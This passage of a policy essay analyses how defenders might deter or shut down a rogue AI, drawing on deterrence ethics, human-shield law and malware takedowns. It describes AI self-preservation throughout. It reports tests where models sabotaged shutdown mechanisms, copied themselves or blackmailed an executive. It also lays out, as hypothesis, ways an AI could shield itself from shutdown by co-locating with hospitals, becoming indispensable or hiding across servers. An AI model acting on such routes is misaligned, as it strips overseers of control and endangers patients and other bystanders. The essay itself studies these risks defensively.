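The shutdown reduces expected deaths if the chance is above about 2.5%. The ordinary average of the two estimates is well above that, but their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease, is below it. Even if the experts agreed on every fact about the shutdown, the decision would still depend on how officials combined their estimates.

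If we also count future generations, and extinction would prevent a hundred times as many lives as exist today, the threshold falls to about one in 4,000. The shutdown then comes out ahead even on the skeptics' estimate. This reasoning could justify killing a hundred million people over a danger that almost certainly isn't real. An AI that wanted to cripple its opponents could also easily exploit it by faking evidence that a different AI was about to kill everyone.

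*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a policy proposal by Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), comes close to accepting this kind of trade. It sorts measures for containing an AI into three classes. Class 0 includes measures that disrupt no more than a single data center, so shutting down the shared data center would probably belong there. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power and production, with "catastrophic collateral damage" accepted to prevent an existential outcome. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

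He reserves Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose power over their own future, and requires authorization at the highest political level and extremely high confidence in the evidence. But he concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly, and suggests operators might need instructions to shut down by default if nobody can reach them. He thinks automatic triggers are generally a poor fit for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage, though he allows them in some extreme cases. The proposal leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, which is what the experts in the example disagree about.

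Ideally, Gruetzemacher would permit each class of containment once the damage to society roughly equals the damage the containment would cause. This prevents officials from shutting down a national grid over a minor theft. But a shutdown can't undo past damage, so it is better to compare its harm with the damage it would still prevent. The case for a shutdown is stronger when an AI has harmed nobody but will release a plague tomorrow than when it has done terrible damage but can do little more. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this elsewhere by comparing the damage from Class 2 with the threat as well as the damage so far.

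### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A threat that works harms nobody, so it may seem acceptable to threaten a strike that would be wrong to carry out. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Claire Finkelstein gives the example of a military commander who may threaten disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. Russell describes the opposing Traditionalist view that people may never threaten what they may not do, except possibly as a bluff.

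Walzer imagines police who prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. He would condemn them even if they never killed anyone, because they would be committed to doing it. He thinks the threat to destroy enemy cities is immoral for the same reason, but he accepts it provisionally as a necessity while countries look for a way out. The defenders' threat is less bad than the police's because the defenders would be aiming at the AI's servers. But it still commits them to a strike that would kill patients, and the gain may be too small to justify the strike.

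Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, attacks the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows would be wrong to do. He describes a defender who can prevent a terrible injustice only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work. The retaliation would do roughly no more harm than the offense, but it would still be wrong to carry out if the offense happened anyway. Kavka concludes that the defender should form the intention, because it would probably save a great many people without hurting anyone. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but this one matters because it deters the offender.

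In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong just because it involves a wrongful conditional intention, although he thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence.

Kavka's conclusion applies to an AI only if the intention to strike is very likely to deter it. People don't know what an unaligned AI values or whether it will believe their threat. If there is a one-in-three chance that it will attack anyway, the defenders run the same risk of having committed themselves to a wrongful strike, and Kavka explicitly assumes that this risk is small.

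They could bluff instead, which Kavka expects to be better in most cases. He makes exceptions for defenders who lie badly or decide as a group, and for those facing shrewd opponents who know them well. All three exceptions fit a government whose messages the AI can read.

This leads to Kavka's second paradox. A rational and morally good person cannot sincerely intend to do something she knows she will have conclusive reasons not to do. Kavka calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", while someone who wants revenge has no such difficulty. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees that deterrence may require a genuine intention to retaliate, and sides with Kavka against the philosopher David Gauthier. According to Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it can also be rational to carry it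 out. Gauthier later withdrew this claim for threats but kept it for assurances, such as a promise to cooperate if the other side does.

Kavka's third paradox is that it could be right for a good person to try to make herself worse, so that she becomes willing to retaliate. She could also hand the decision to a vengeful person or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Defenders might be tempted to hand it to an AI they have trained to care about stopping its opponent but not about hospital patients. They would then have built another AI whose values people don't share, and put it in charge of the city's infrastructure. Even if such an AI would make the threat believable, building it seems a very bad way to reduce the danger from unaligned AI.

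An automatic switch wouldn't relieve the defenders of responsibility. Walzer considers a computer that answers a nuclear attack by firing missiles without further human decision. The people who designed and ordered it would be responsible for the second attack, because they planned it and intended it to happen if the first one did.

The defenders can avoid much of this by threatening only what they could rightly do. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, asks whether any use of nuclear weapons is both morally justified and extensive enough to support a deterrent. For an AI, the answer depends largely on its separable assets. In the earlier model, threatening 40 units of separable assets deterred the AI, but threatening 30 did not. The defenders could justify either strike much more easily than destroying the shared data center.

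### Ramsey's use of collateral harm

Ramsey tried to answer Kenny's question for nuclear weapons by proposing a deterrent that did not threaten murder. He agreed with the Traditionalists that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to threaten it with the intention of carrying it out. He therefore proposed that the United States aim only at military targets. Even a war against those targets would kill so many nearby civilians that he thought the prospect would deter an enemy. Americans would foresee these deaths and could point them out in advance, but would not intend them.

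Ramsey had to add to this argument because deaths proportionate to the value of each target might be too few to deter anyone. He answered that a threat of disproportionate harm need not be a disproportionate threat, because it protects world peace and not the value of one missile base. If this was still not enough, possessing weapons that could destroy cities would leave the enemy unsure what might happen in the confusion of war. As a last resort, a country could appear committed to attacking cities without being so.

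Walzer replies that Ramsey's answer about proportionality sets no limit on how many deaths a country may threaten, as long as it isn't aiming at the victims. He also argues that people who design a strategy around civilian deaths are responsible for those deaths, even if they call them collateral. O'Donovan's test supports him. If all Soviet civilians had become immune to fallout, an American strike on a missile base would still have served its purpose, but Ramsey's threat would have deterred much less. On the last two steps, Walzer adds that people are responsible for the threats they rely on, even when they never state them.

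Ramsey's argument fails against an AI that doesn't care about hospital patients, because the prospect of their deaths would not deter it. The defenders therefore gain nothing by relying on those deaths. Their position is morally better than Ramsey's, but their threat is weaker.

Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, asks strategists to debate whether accurate nuclear weapons with small yields strengthen deterrence by making a response more credible. On Ramsey's theory, they might also weaken it by killing fewer of the people whose deaths were supposed to frighten the enemy. If the enemy is an AI indifferent to human deaths, sparing people doesn't weaken deterrence, provided the weapon does the AI as much damage.

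The AI might not be entirely indifferent to people's deaths, since it may need technicians or paying customers. If it does, killing many of them would hurt it, and Ramsey's argument would regain some force. Walzer's reply would too, because the defenders would again be using people's deaths, this time among their own population, to frighten an opponent.

### Defenders whose limits the AI can predict

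Some of the defenders may be AI systems trained to follow rules like these. An unaligned AI could learn which threats they would not carry out by reading the published rules, watching how the defenders behave, or running a copy of one to see how it responds.

In the earlier model, the AI was unsure how much benefit people would see in a strike. For a building where a strike would cause 60 units of harm to people, it put the chance of a strike at 0.4 and expected to lose 40, more than the 30 it could gain by attacking. If it then learns that the defender will never cause more than 50 units of harm, the chance of a strike falls to zero and the AI attacks. It can also look for other buildings where a strike would cause slightly more harm than the limit allows. An honest defender can't bluff to prevent this, but it could refuse to discuss its limits.

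Predictability also strengthens permitted threats. Suppose 32 units of the AI's assets are separable. If the AI thinks there is a 90% chance of losing them, it expects to lose 28.8 units and attacks. If it knows that the defender's rules require disabling those assets after any attack, it expects to lose all 32 and holds back. A rule against striking first would also give the AI the reassurance that deterrence needs. This is close to Gauthier's later position that a defender that reliably keeps its word can give believable assurances even if it can't sincerely threaten a wrongful strike.

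Strict rules also protect people from the defenders. An AI defender with broad discretion could mistake a harmless process for an attack and shut down a hospital, and if many copies ran in different cities, they might all make the same mistake. An opponent that could predict how the AI weighed evidence could trick it into such a shutdown. A firm limit on the harm it may cause makes this manipulation much less useful and makes hospitals more willing to let it control their power.

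But an absolute limit could be disastrous in the rare case where exceeding it would save far more people. It may be best to bind AI defenders strictly and leave decisions about the most harmful strikes to human officials, who would be harder for the unaligned AI to predict. That would restore some of the AI's uncertainty about whether shared targets would be struck, without anyone having to train a ruthless defender. However, officials would be slower, and under pressure they might approve the kind of strike that the defenders' rules forbid.

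## Whether an AI could shield itself deliberately

An AI that can estimate how much harm the defenders will accept has a reason to look for places where a strike would cause more than that. Armies and armed groups have long used human shields in a similar way, keeping people near a target to deter an attack on it. The law and history of human shields concern conflicts between humans, so applying them to an AI is an inference.

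### The ban on human shields

The 1949 Geneva Conventions forbid warring parties from using civilians or prisoners to make a place immune from attack, and Additional Protocol I repeats the ban. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Human Shields* distinguishes active shielding (moving civilians to a target) from passive shielding (moving the target to civilians). IRSEM, a French military research institute, gives the passive example of ISIS moving its weapons depots in Raqqa into the city's most crowded neighborhoods in 2016. An AI that rented servers beside a hospital's would be doing something similar.

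Even if the law of war covered AIs, the ban on using civilians as shields would apply poorly to the shared data center. The ban concerns where civilians are, and the hospital's patients may be miles from the machines that hold their records. The US Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) extends the ban to using civilian objects as shields, and the hospital's disks might count as such objects.

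When one side uses shields, Article 51(8) of the Protocol still requires the other side to meet all its own duties, including taking precautions and counting civilian harm. The Department of Defense accepts this rule but complains that in practice it helps a ruthless opponent's propaganda, because the public looks only at what the attacker should have done.

### Iraq's hostages in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and began seizing foreigners within hours. By late October, according to the CIA paper *Putting Noncombatants at Risk* (2003), Iraq had sent more than 800 men from Western countries, Japan and Kuwait to at least 30 sites, and perhaps as many as 70. The sites included dams, refineries and suspected weapons plants. Former captives said that guards kept eight to ten people at each site and moved them every three or four days. On December 6, a little over a month before the American-led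 coalition began bombing, Iraq announced that all foreigners could leave.

So nobody found out what the coalition's pilots would have done. *Human Shields and the Gulf War* (De la Paz 2023) uses newly available archives to study what the coalition's leaders had planned. They had accepted that there could be hostage deaths. They could not have avoided every shielded site, partly because they did not know where all the hostages were. But they planned special precautions and a rescue operation in Kuwait City, which would have exposed their own forces to extra risk. The hostages would probably have affected how the coalition attacked more than whether it attacked.

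The CIA judged that shields had brought Saddam Hussein "only marginal gains" and clear disadvantages. It was hardly neutral, writing two months before the United States invaded Iraq, but de la Paz's findings are consistent with its judgment. Saddam still used the tactic repeatedly. In January 1991 his government threatened to place about 20 captured coalition soldiers at likely targets, but apparently did not, and in November 1997 hundreds of Iraqi families moved into some 80 palaces and industrial sites.

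Iraq had more success with the ancient temple of Ur. The Department of Defense reports that Iraq parked two fighter jets beside it and that the American commander left them alone, both to spare the temple and because Iraq had already put the jets out of action by leaving them without a runway or servicing equipment. The same report claims that public promises to spare populated areas led Iraq to move more equipment into them. This is one side's account of its enemy's motives, though the behavior would have made sense.

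Shields can also fail because the attacker doesn't know about them. On February 13, 1991, coalition aircraft bombed a bunker in Baghdad that planners had identified as a command center. The bombing killed several hundred civilians who were sheltering on the floor above. The Department of Defense says it did not know they were there and might have waited if it had.

### Whether shielded people should count for less

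Some lawyers and officials think that attackers should give less weight to civilians used as shields when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. Their main argument, made by the Israeli policy institute JCFA, is that once an armed group knows its enemy will protect civilians even at a military disadvantage, it will use civilians as shields. Leaked legal opinions of unverified origin, which appeared after Sri Lanka's civil war, similarly proposed giving the government extra latitude because the Tamil Tigers had used shields so widely. Some also reasoned that since nobody could tell who had volunteered, the government did not have to count the shields at all.

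Opponents reply that people forced into danger have done nothing to lose their rights, and that their captor's crime can't forfeit those rights for them. They add that the law presumes people to be civilians in case of doubt, so uncertainty about who volunteered is a reason to count everyone. Lawyers disagree about people who volunteer as shields, and some regard them as taking part in the fighting. That exception doesn't help the defenders in the shared data center case, because the hospital's patients haven't volunteered. Counting shields for less would also give every attacker a reason to claim that its victims were shields.

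IRSEM notes that there are very few studies of human shields outside legal scholarship, so there is little evidence on whether discounting reduces their use. *Human shields* (Humphreys, 2026) offers a formal model, still unfinished and without data. Rebels choose what share of their fighters, r, to place among civilians, and a state chooses how much force to use there. With each unit of force, the state loses θ, because it minds killing civilians, and gains k × r, because force achieves more where there are more fighters to hit. The state therefore attacks there only if r is greater than θ/k.

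Rebels who know both numbers mingle up to that limit, and the state never attacks. If θ is 0.3 and k is 0.5, they place 60% of their fighters among civilians. If the state halves the weight it gives to civilian deaths, θ falls to 0.15 and only 30% of the fighters mingle. Discounting then reduces shielding without killing anyone. But when the rebels are unsure how much the state minds civilian deaths, some of them will mingle too much and the state will attack. Humphreys conjectures that discounting would lead to more violence in that case, which is surely the more realistic one.

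The defenders of the shared data center face a further problem because an AI may be able to decide how many people to put at risk, while Humphreys's rebels decide only how many of their own fighters to expose. In the earlier model, the AI could safely attack if a strike would do people at least 70 units of harm. Suppose the defenders count only half of all harm to shielded people. If a strike on a building would do 80 units of harm, they count 40. The chance of a strike then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is enough for the threat to deter the AI.

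The AI can respond by bringing in more tenants until a strike would do 140 units of harm. The defenders would count only 70 of those units, so the threat would fail again. Discounting would then have put twice as many people in danger as the AI needed without it. The defenders would still strike after three attacks in ten, and each of those strikes would do more harm than good, because the benefit in this example is never above 100.

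### What a shield would cost an AI

How much any of this would appeal to an AI depends on how large the drawbacks are, which nobody appears to have estimated. The drawbacks described below are inferences from how computing and business ordinarily work.

The simplest way for an AI to shield itself is to run in a building that also serves hospitals or emergency dispatchers. It might pay more rent there and be monitored more closely. It might also work more slowly, because large models run best on many processors close together, and a crowded building may not have enough free space. The jets at Ur are an extreme case of this trade-off, since the only place they were safe was one where they were of no use. Sharing a building protects the AI mainly from crude weapons. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, points out that a model acts only through ordinary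 software, so whoever controls that software can still cut it off.

An AI could instead become the cheapest supplier of something people cannot do without. In the running example, it would cut its bookkeeping prices until most firms in the city used it to pay their staff. It would lose income and have to use much of its computing power for customers instead of its own goals. It would also attract auditors and angry rivals. Above all, it would depend more on the city's prosperity, and so would lose more by attacking the city (K in the earlier model).

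The protection could be considerable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that people may be unable to shut down an AI that is part of power grids, communications and finance without enormous harm to society. It also quotes a clause from a bill that would have required developers to consider, before a full shutdown, whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause is sensible, but an AI could use a rule like that to work out which customers would make it harder to shut down.

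Hiding would protect an AI by making every strike broader. Suppose it runs on 5 of 100 servers that matter equally to other users. Defenders who know which five can stop it by disabling only those, while defenders who don't know may have to disable all 100 and do 20 times the harm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward when an AI is confined to data centers and much harder when it has spread to personal computers. Spreading out would slow the AI, because scattered machines exchange data slowly and their owners switch them off at night. The AI also could not hide completely, because an attacker holds back only if it knows whom it would hurt, as the Baghdad bunker showed. The AI would therefore have to let people know roughly where it was.

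Finally, an AI could arrange for a vital service to fail whenever it did. Some industrial systems have this property by accident. Perez explains that operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because cutting the power in the middle of a reaction can release the gases they were trying to contain. He also imagines a misaligned agent that diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restore the water at once, since the plants need days to recover. An AI that created such a link on purpose would risk being removed along with it if its owners found out, and an accidental crash of the AI would reveal the link to them.

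### Shielding that looks like ordinary business

Apart from such a link, these shields look much like normal commerce. Companies rent cheap space, undercut their rivals and spread their work over several sites for reliability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition alone could make AI impossible to remove, without anyone intending it. In their scenario, firms hand decisions to AI because slower firms lose money. People then need more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse.

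Shutdowns could have a similar effect. When people must switch off some of their AI systems, to save money or because they are worried, they will presumably start with the ones that nobody needs. After several rounds, most of the remaining systems would be hard to do without, even if none of them had tried to become so.

Intent is hard to establish in human wars for the same reason. The Middle East Institute notes that about 2.3 million people live in Gaza's 140 square miles, so almost any position there is close to civilians. The institute considers it unclear whether Hamas fighters who used civilian buildings did so to deter attack, whereas JCFA treats this as a deliberate tactic. Even fighters who deliberately mingle with civilians can have different motives. Humphreys mentions some who want camouflage, some who count on the enemy's reluctance to kill civilians, and some who want to expose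 how little the enemy values civilian life.

By a rough calculation, the defenders could learn little from where an AI runs. Suppose 1 AI in 100 wants a shield and always chooses a shared building, while 60% of the others choose one because it is cheap. Finding an AI in a shared building would then raise the probability that it wants a shield from 1% to only about 1.7%. The defenders would learn more if they found that the AI had turned down a cheaper site with no other tenants. If half of the AIs that want a shield would do that, and only 2% of the others, the probability rises to about 20%. Even then, the AI probably had an ordinary reason, such as wanting to be near its customers.

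According to the Red Cross commentary *Rule 97. Human Shields*, someone is guilty of using human shields only if they put civilians and military objectives together on purpose, in order to prevent an attack. The attacker's legal duties to the civilians are the same whether or not this was deliberate. Morally, too, the patients' claim not to be killed doesn't depend on why the AI placed itself alongside their records.

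Intent matters more for predicting what the AI will do next. If it chose the building for the low rent, the owner could probably get it to move by offering a discount elsewhere. An AI that chose the building to use the hospital as a shield will refuse the offer, or accept it and then look for another hospital.

### Dependence that an AI earns or coerces

People can come to depend on an AI because it serves them well or because it has taken away their alternatives. Suppose a hospital's old records contractor provided a service worth 60 units, and the AI provides one worth 80. If the contractor is still in business, the hospital loses about 20 units when the AI is shut down. If the AI has sabotaged the contractor and the hospital has to go back to paper, which is worth 10, it loses 70. The AI's coercion accounts for 50 of those 70 units.

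However, the contractor may have closed because all its customers preferred the AI. The hospital would again lose 70 units, although nobody had coerced it. A defender deciding whether to strike today faces the same harm in both cases.

The difference matters earlier, because regulators can act against sabotage or fraud as soon as they find it, without proving that the AI is dangerous. An AI that has earned its position can also lose it to a better or cheaper rival, and until then its customers get a better service. A hospital that knowingly accepted the risk in exchange for that service has a weaker complaint than one that the AI trapped, although its patients may never have had a say.

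Popularity alone gives an AI little protection, at least at first. Perez recounts that three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to it and to a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore access worldwide until July 1. Customers had hardly had time to become dependent on Fable 5, and Anthropic itself argued that other public models had comparable abilities. Officials might have hesitated much longer over a model that had managed hospital records for three years.

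### How the defenders could reply

*Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists several responses to the tactic, including better enforcement of the ban, publicity that makes it look illegitimate, and military measures to get around the shields. Prosecution and shame deter only those who fear them, so they might discourage people who knowingly host an unaligned AI, but probably not the AI itself.

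The defenders could announce in advance that they will strike no matter who is in the way. In 1990 the coalition's members declared that hostages would not stop them, and de la Paz suggests that American leaders may also have wanted to discourage others from copying Iraq. If so, the effect on Saddam himself was limited, since he threatened to use shields again within weeks of releasing the hostages.

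The threat can work even if the AI doubts the announcement. At the shared data center, where the chance of a strike is otherwise 20%, it works if the AI thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that the announcement is sincere. If the building held so many vital services that the defenders would otherwise never strike, the AI would have to put that chance above 30%. The announcement might also frighten the hospital into moving its records, which would weaken the shield whatever the AI believed.

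The policy fails badly if the AI is more skeptical than that. The AI attacks, and the defenders must either kill patients for little benefit or show every other AI that they were bluffing. An AI might also use small thefts to find out whether the announcement had exceptions.

People could instead refuse to depend on the AI. A city could forbid hospitals and utilities from buying essential services from any AI that nobody has examined, or require them to keep a working alternative. This would protect people even if the AI ignored threats. But each hospital saves money by using the cheapest supplier, while the whole city bears the risk of being unable to shut that supplier down. Customers may also not know they are dealing with an AI, as with the bookkeeping firm in the running example.

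Refusal can also come too late. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario in which an AI that is only trying to optimize energy systems in Europe and the United States destabilizes them. Governments then pull AI out of critical infrastructure, public services get worse and unrest grows. In such a situation, withdrawing AI causes some of the harm that made people reluctant to withdraw it.

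The last reply is to compensate people for their losses from a strike. A compensation fund would make the data center's tenants less likely to obstruct the defenders or sue them, and an AI that knew about the fund might think a strike more likely. But the fund would shift most of the loss to taxpayers without reducing it, and could do nothing for a patient who died. If 50 of the 80 units of harm at the shared data center were lost property and income and 30 were deaths, the AI could still expect the deaths to make officials hesitate. Compensation might also strengthen the shield, because a hospital that expects payment has less reason to buy a backup. The city could prevent this by paying in full only the tenants who had kept a backup.

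### Whether any AI system has done this

None of the works discussed here reports an AI system choosing its location or role so that people would hesitate to shut it down. There may be a case in news reports or company records that these works do not cover, but for now deliberate shielding by an AI is a hypothesis.

Researchers have often seen ordinary resistance to shutdown in tests. Perez cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that agents tried to copy themselves to another machine in a handful of tests, but cautions that these results do not show that the systems want to survive.

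The closest thing to shielding comes from a test in which Anthropic placed models in a simulated company and threatened to decommission them. Leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. Blackmail, like a shield, gives the person deciding on a shutdown a reason not to go ahead. But these models threatened that person directly, rather than making themselves useful to bystanders or moving onto systems that bystanders use.

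Perez warns that such scenarios are artificial, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often they would resist in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance was only about 16%. Some agents shut down too readily. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 spread over machines that other people needed. Any protection this gave them appears to have been accidental, since they seem to have focused mainly on the benchmark's scoring.

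Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system may value continuing over stopping and still not resist, because resistance also requires a plan and the means to carry it out. To shield itself deliberately, an AI would also have to know who else uses a building, have some freedom to choose where it runs or whom it serves, and expect people to refrain from striking it to spare those other users.

Researchers could test for deliberate shielding fairly cheaply. They could give an agent a task and a simulated choice between two hosting sites, an empty one and a more expensive one that also serves a hospital, and warn it in half the runs that its operators may shut it down. If it chose the hospital's site in 10% of the runs without the warning and 40% of the runs with it, that would be the first real evidence of shielding, and varying the price would show how much the agent was willing to pay. The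 researchers would also need runs with a different warning, such as one about unreliable power, to check whether the agent chose the hospital's site because it assumed the building had better generators.

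## Selective attack and separation in advance

When an AI runs in the same building that holds a hospital's records, whatever the reason, defenders want to disable the AI and keep the hospital running. In a crisis, they have to work with the infrastructure as it is. If they start years earlier, they can change it so that more of the AI's assets can be separated from the systems people need.

### From one account to one building

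At the shared data center, the defenders have four fairly selective means, listed here from narrowest to broadest.

| Means | What the defenders need | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Close the AI's account | The name on the account and the cloud provider's help | The AI's customers |
| Isolate its servers | A list of the machines and someone who still controls them | Other tenants of those machines |
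| Cut off a network segment | A map of the network and its operator's help | Every tenant on the segment |
| Cut the site's power | The address, and control of both the utility's switch and the generators | Every tenant, and perhaps the neighbors |

More selective attacks require more knowledge. Cutting the power requires knowing only which building the AI runs in, but closing its account requires working out which customer it is. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises recognized this problem. Smith and colleagues report that the government would see little of the AI's behavior and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. Participants also wanted to know who was behind the attack. They favored working with China to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and confronting China if it was responsible, but they thought they could not do both.

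Participants wanted to be able to arrange shutdowns at short notice with the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run robots and control systems. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might ignore a command. Concerns about security and civil rights also came up in two of the exercises. Those concerns are reasonable, because anyone who steals control of such a switch can turn off a hospital's equipment.

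A cloud provider can usually close a customer's account for breach of contract without going to court. Officials who want to disconnect a whole segment or site over the operator's objection need a warrant or an emergency power, and they may need one in every country where they act.

These methods can remove only the copies that the defenders have found. Suppose the AI has 10 copies, and the defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one independently. They find all 10 about 60% of the time. With 100 copies, they find them all less than 1% of the time, and a single survivor can make new ones. Closing accounts one by one also warns the remaining copies, so the defenders should act everywhere at once if they can. Vermeer argues that governments could respond quickly at many sites if they had coordinated before the crisis. A few missed copies matter less if the purpose is punishment, because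 an AI that expects to lose 95 of its 100 copies may still be deterred if replacing them is slow and expensive.

### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

There is little experience of removing AI agents from other people's machines, apart from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Companies and police have spent much longer acting against malicious software, which also runs on computers whose owners have done nothing wrong.

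In 2014 Microsoft wanted to disrupt two families of malicious programs that relied heavily on No-IP, a dynamic DNS service that gives a computer a fixed name, or hostname, even when its internet address changes. People use these hostnames to reach a camera or a small website at home, but criminals also use them to stay in contact with machines they have infected. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports Microsoft's claims that criminals had used the service against more than 7.4 million Windows users and that No-IP hosted 93% of the domains these programs used.

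On June 30 Microsoft took over 23 of No-IP's domains under a court order it had obtained without No-IP's knowledge. It planned to block the malicious hostnames and pass the remaining traffic on to No-IP. But Microsoft's servers failed to answer the usual queries, which No-IP put at billions a day, and legitimate hostnames stopped working too.

The two companies described the harm differently. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) counts nearly 5 million hostnames that went offline and 1.8 million customer websites and devices that people could not reach. Microsoft blamed a technical error and told Lemos's publication, eWeek, that "some customers" without infected devices had temporarily lost service. Microsoft also acknowledged outages for "a number of" customers in *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, a joint statement with No-IP's parent company. It does not seem to have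 published its own count.

Microsoft and No-IP also disagreed about how many hostnames deserved blocking. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft had listed more than 18,400, but No-IP could find only a little over 2,000 of them still active. No-IP later gave the size of Microsoft's list as 22,000. If No-IP's counts are right, Microsoft took down roughly 2,500 hostnames for each active malicious one. Even if all 22,000 had been active, the ratio would be more than 200 to 1. No-IP was in a legal dispute with Microsoft when it began publishing its figures. Many of its hostnames were also probably idle, so far fewer people may have noticed the outage than the number of hostnames suggests. But some users lost something important. No-IP (2014) quotes a man who used its service to watch over his aging father through security cameras, which let the father live fairly independently.

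Microsoft had agreed by July 2 to return the domains. No-IP got the last one back on July 3 and expected service to be normal within another day.

No-IP could have disabled one hostname at a time, but Microsoft acted without No-IP and took over whole domains. No-IP claimed that an email to its abuse team would have been enough. According to the settlement statement, No-IP did act immediately once it saw Microsoft's evidence, but it had not detected the malware itself until then. Cooperation might therefore have spared most users if Microsoft had shared what it knew. However, an AI that could read the operator's email would also learn of the defenders' plan.

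The breadth of the seizure had one benefit. *Gone fubar*, by a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, estimates that the seizure affected at least 25% of the sophisticated hacking groups the company was tracking. A broad cutoff can likewise hit copies of an AI that nobody has found. But defenders can't count on this benefit when they weigh it against the harm to everyone else, because they don't know whether such copies exist or where they are.

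### Deleting malware by remote command

An operation against a program called PlugX did much less harm. Hackers working for the Chinese government used PlugX to control Windows computers and steal information from them, usually without the owners noticing. Courthouse News reports that in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server controlling the infected machines, and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The malware's code included a way to delete itself, which whoever controlled the server could trigger.

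The FBI determined through its own tests, before using the deletion commands on anyone's computer, that they did not affect a machine's legitimate functions or collect the contents of its files. It then used them on computers in the United States under nine court warrants, the first issued in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

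It is harder to tell how complete the operation was. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) cites an FBI figure of at least 45,000 US internet addresses that had exchanged messages with the server since September 2023. That is about ten times the number of computers the FBI cleaned, but the two figures don't show what share it missed, since one computer may use many addresses over a year and several computers may share one.

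The method had gaps, though. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* explains that a deletion command could not reach computers kept off the network or infected flash drives that nobody had plugged in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes a second method Sekoia proposed, which would have run new code on each machine to clean connected drives as well. That would have been more thorough, but running new code on strangers' computers presumably carries a greater risk of damaging them. Sekoia let the authorities in each affected country decide whether to disinfect machines there.

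This nearly harmless removal took about 16 months from the discovery of the server to the last warrant. An AI might not give the defenders that long, and it would also be a harder target. PlugX contained a command to delete itself and did not change when the FBI began using it. An adaptive AI could remove any such command and move its remaining copies as soon as some disappeared. It might also have no central server for police to capture, because each copy could decide for itself what to do.

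Human opponents already try to resist removal. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a network of more than 200,000 hijacked cameras, routers and other devices whose operators tried to stop the FBI from disrupting it. They failed, but an AI could try many more countermeasures, and faster.

PlugX can run unnoticed on an ordinary home computer, while a highly capable model may need expensive processors and a lot of electricity. Defenders therefore have fewer places to search for copies, though this advantage shrinks as developers learn to run capable models on smaller machines.

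### Software for removing a rogue AI

Vermeer considers two speculative software tools that could follow a rogue AI onto the machines it uses. The first, which he calls digital vermin and credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself widely and use up computing power on worthless calculations, leaving less for the AI. It would have to break into machines and modify itself to keep competing with the AI, and ideally it would have an off switch for when the crisis was over.

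Vermeer expects the necessary hacking skill to exist by then, because the rogue AI would presumably have it too. He is less sure that the tool could keep up with a powerful AI, which might adapt and destroy it. He treats the off switch as optional, partly because the AI might find and use it. In the shared data center, however, a program that takes computing power wherever it can would also take it from the hospital. Without a reliable off switch, the defenders would have to remove both the AI and the tool from the hospital's servers.

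The second tool, a hunter/killer AI, would find and remove copies of the rogue AI. It would have to outperform an adaptive opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep the tool safe might also make it lose. But the defenders could run their tool on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from machines whose owners were trying to remove it. A rogue AI that quietly rented good servers would be at less of a disadvantage.

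Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown and would do less damage to infrastructure. But he doubts that either of those would work, so the comparison doesn't show that these tools would. In the PlugX operation, the FBI could check its commands against a fixed program before using them. Nobody could fully test a hunter/killer tool, because its opponent would keep changing. If the tool mistook the hospital's software for part of the AI, it would cause the harm that selective action is meant to prevent.

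### Preparing for an emergency shutdown

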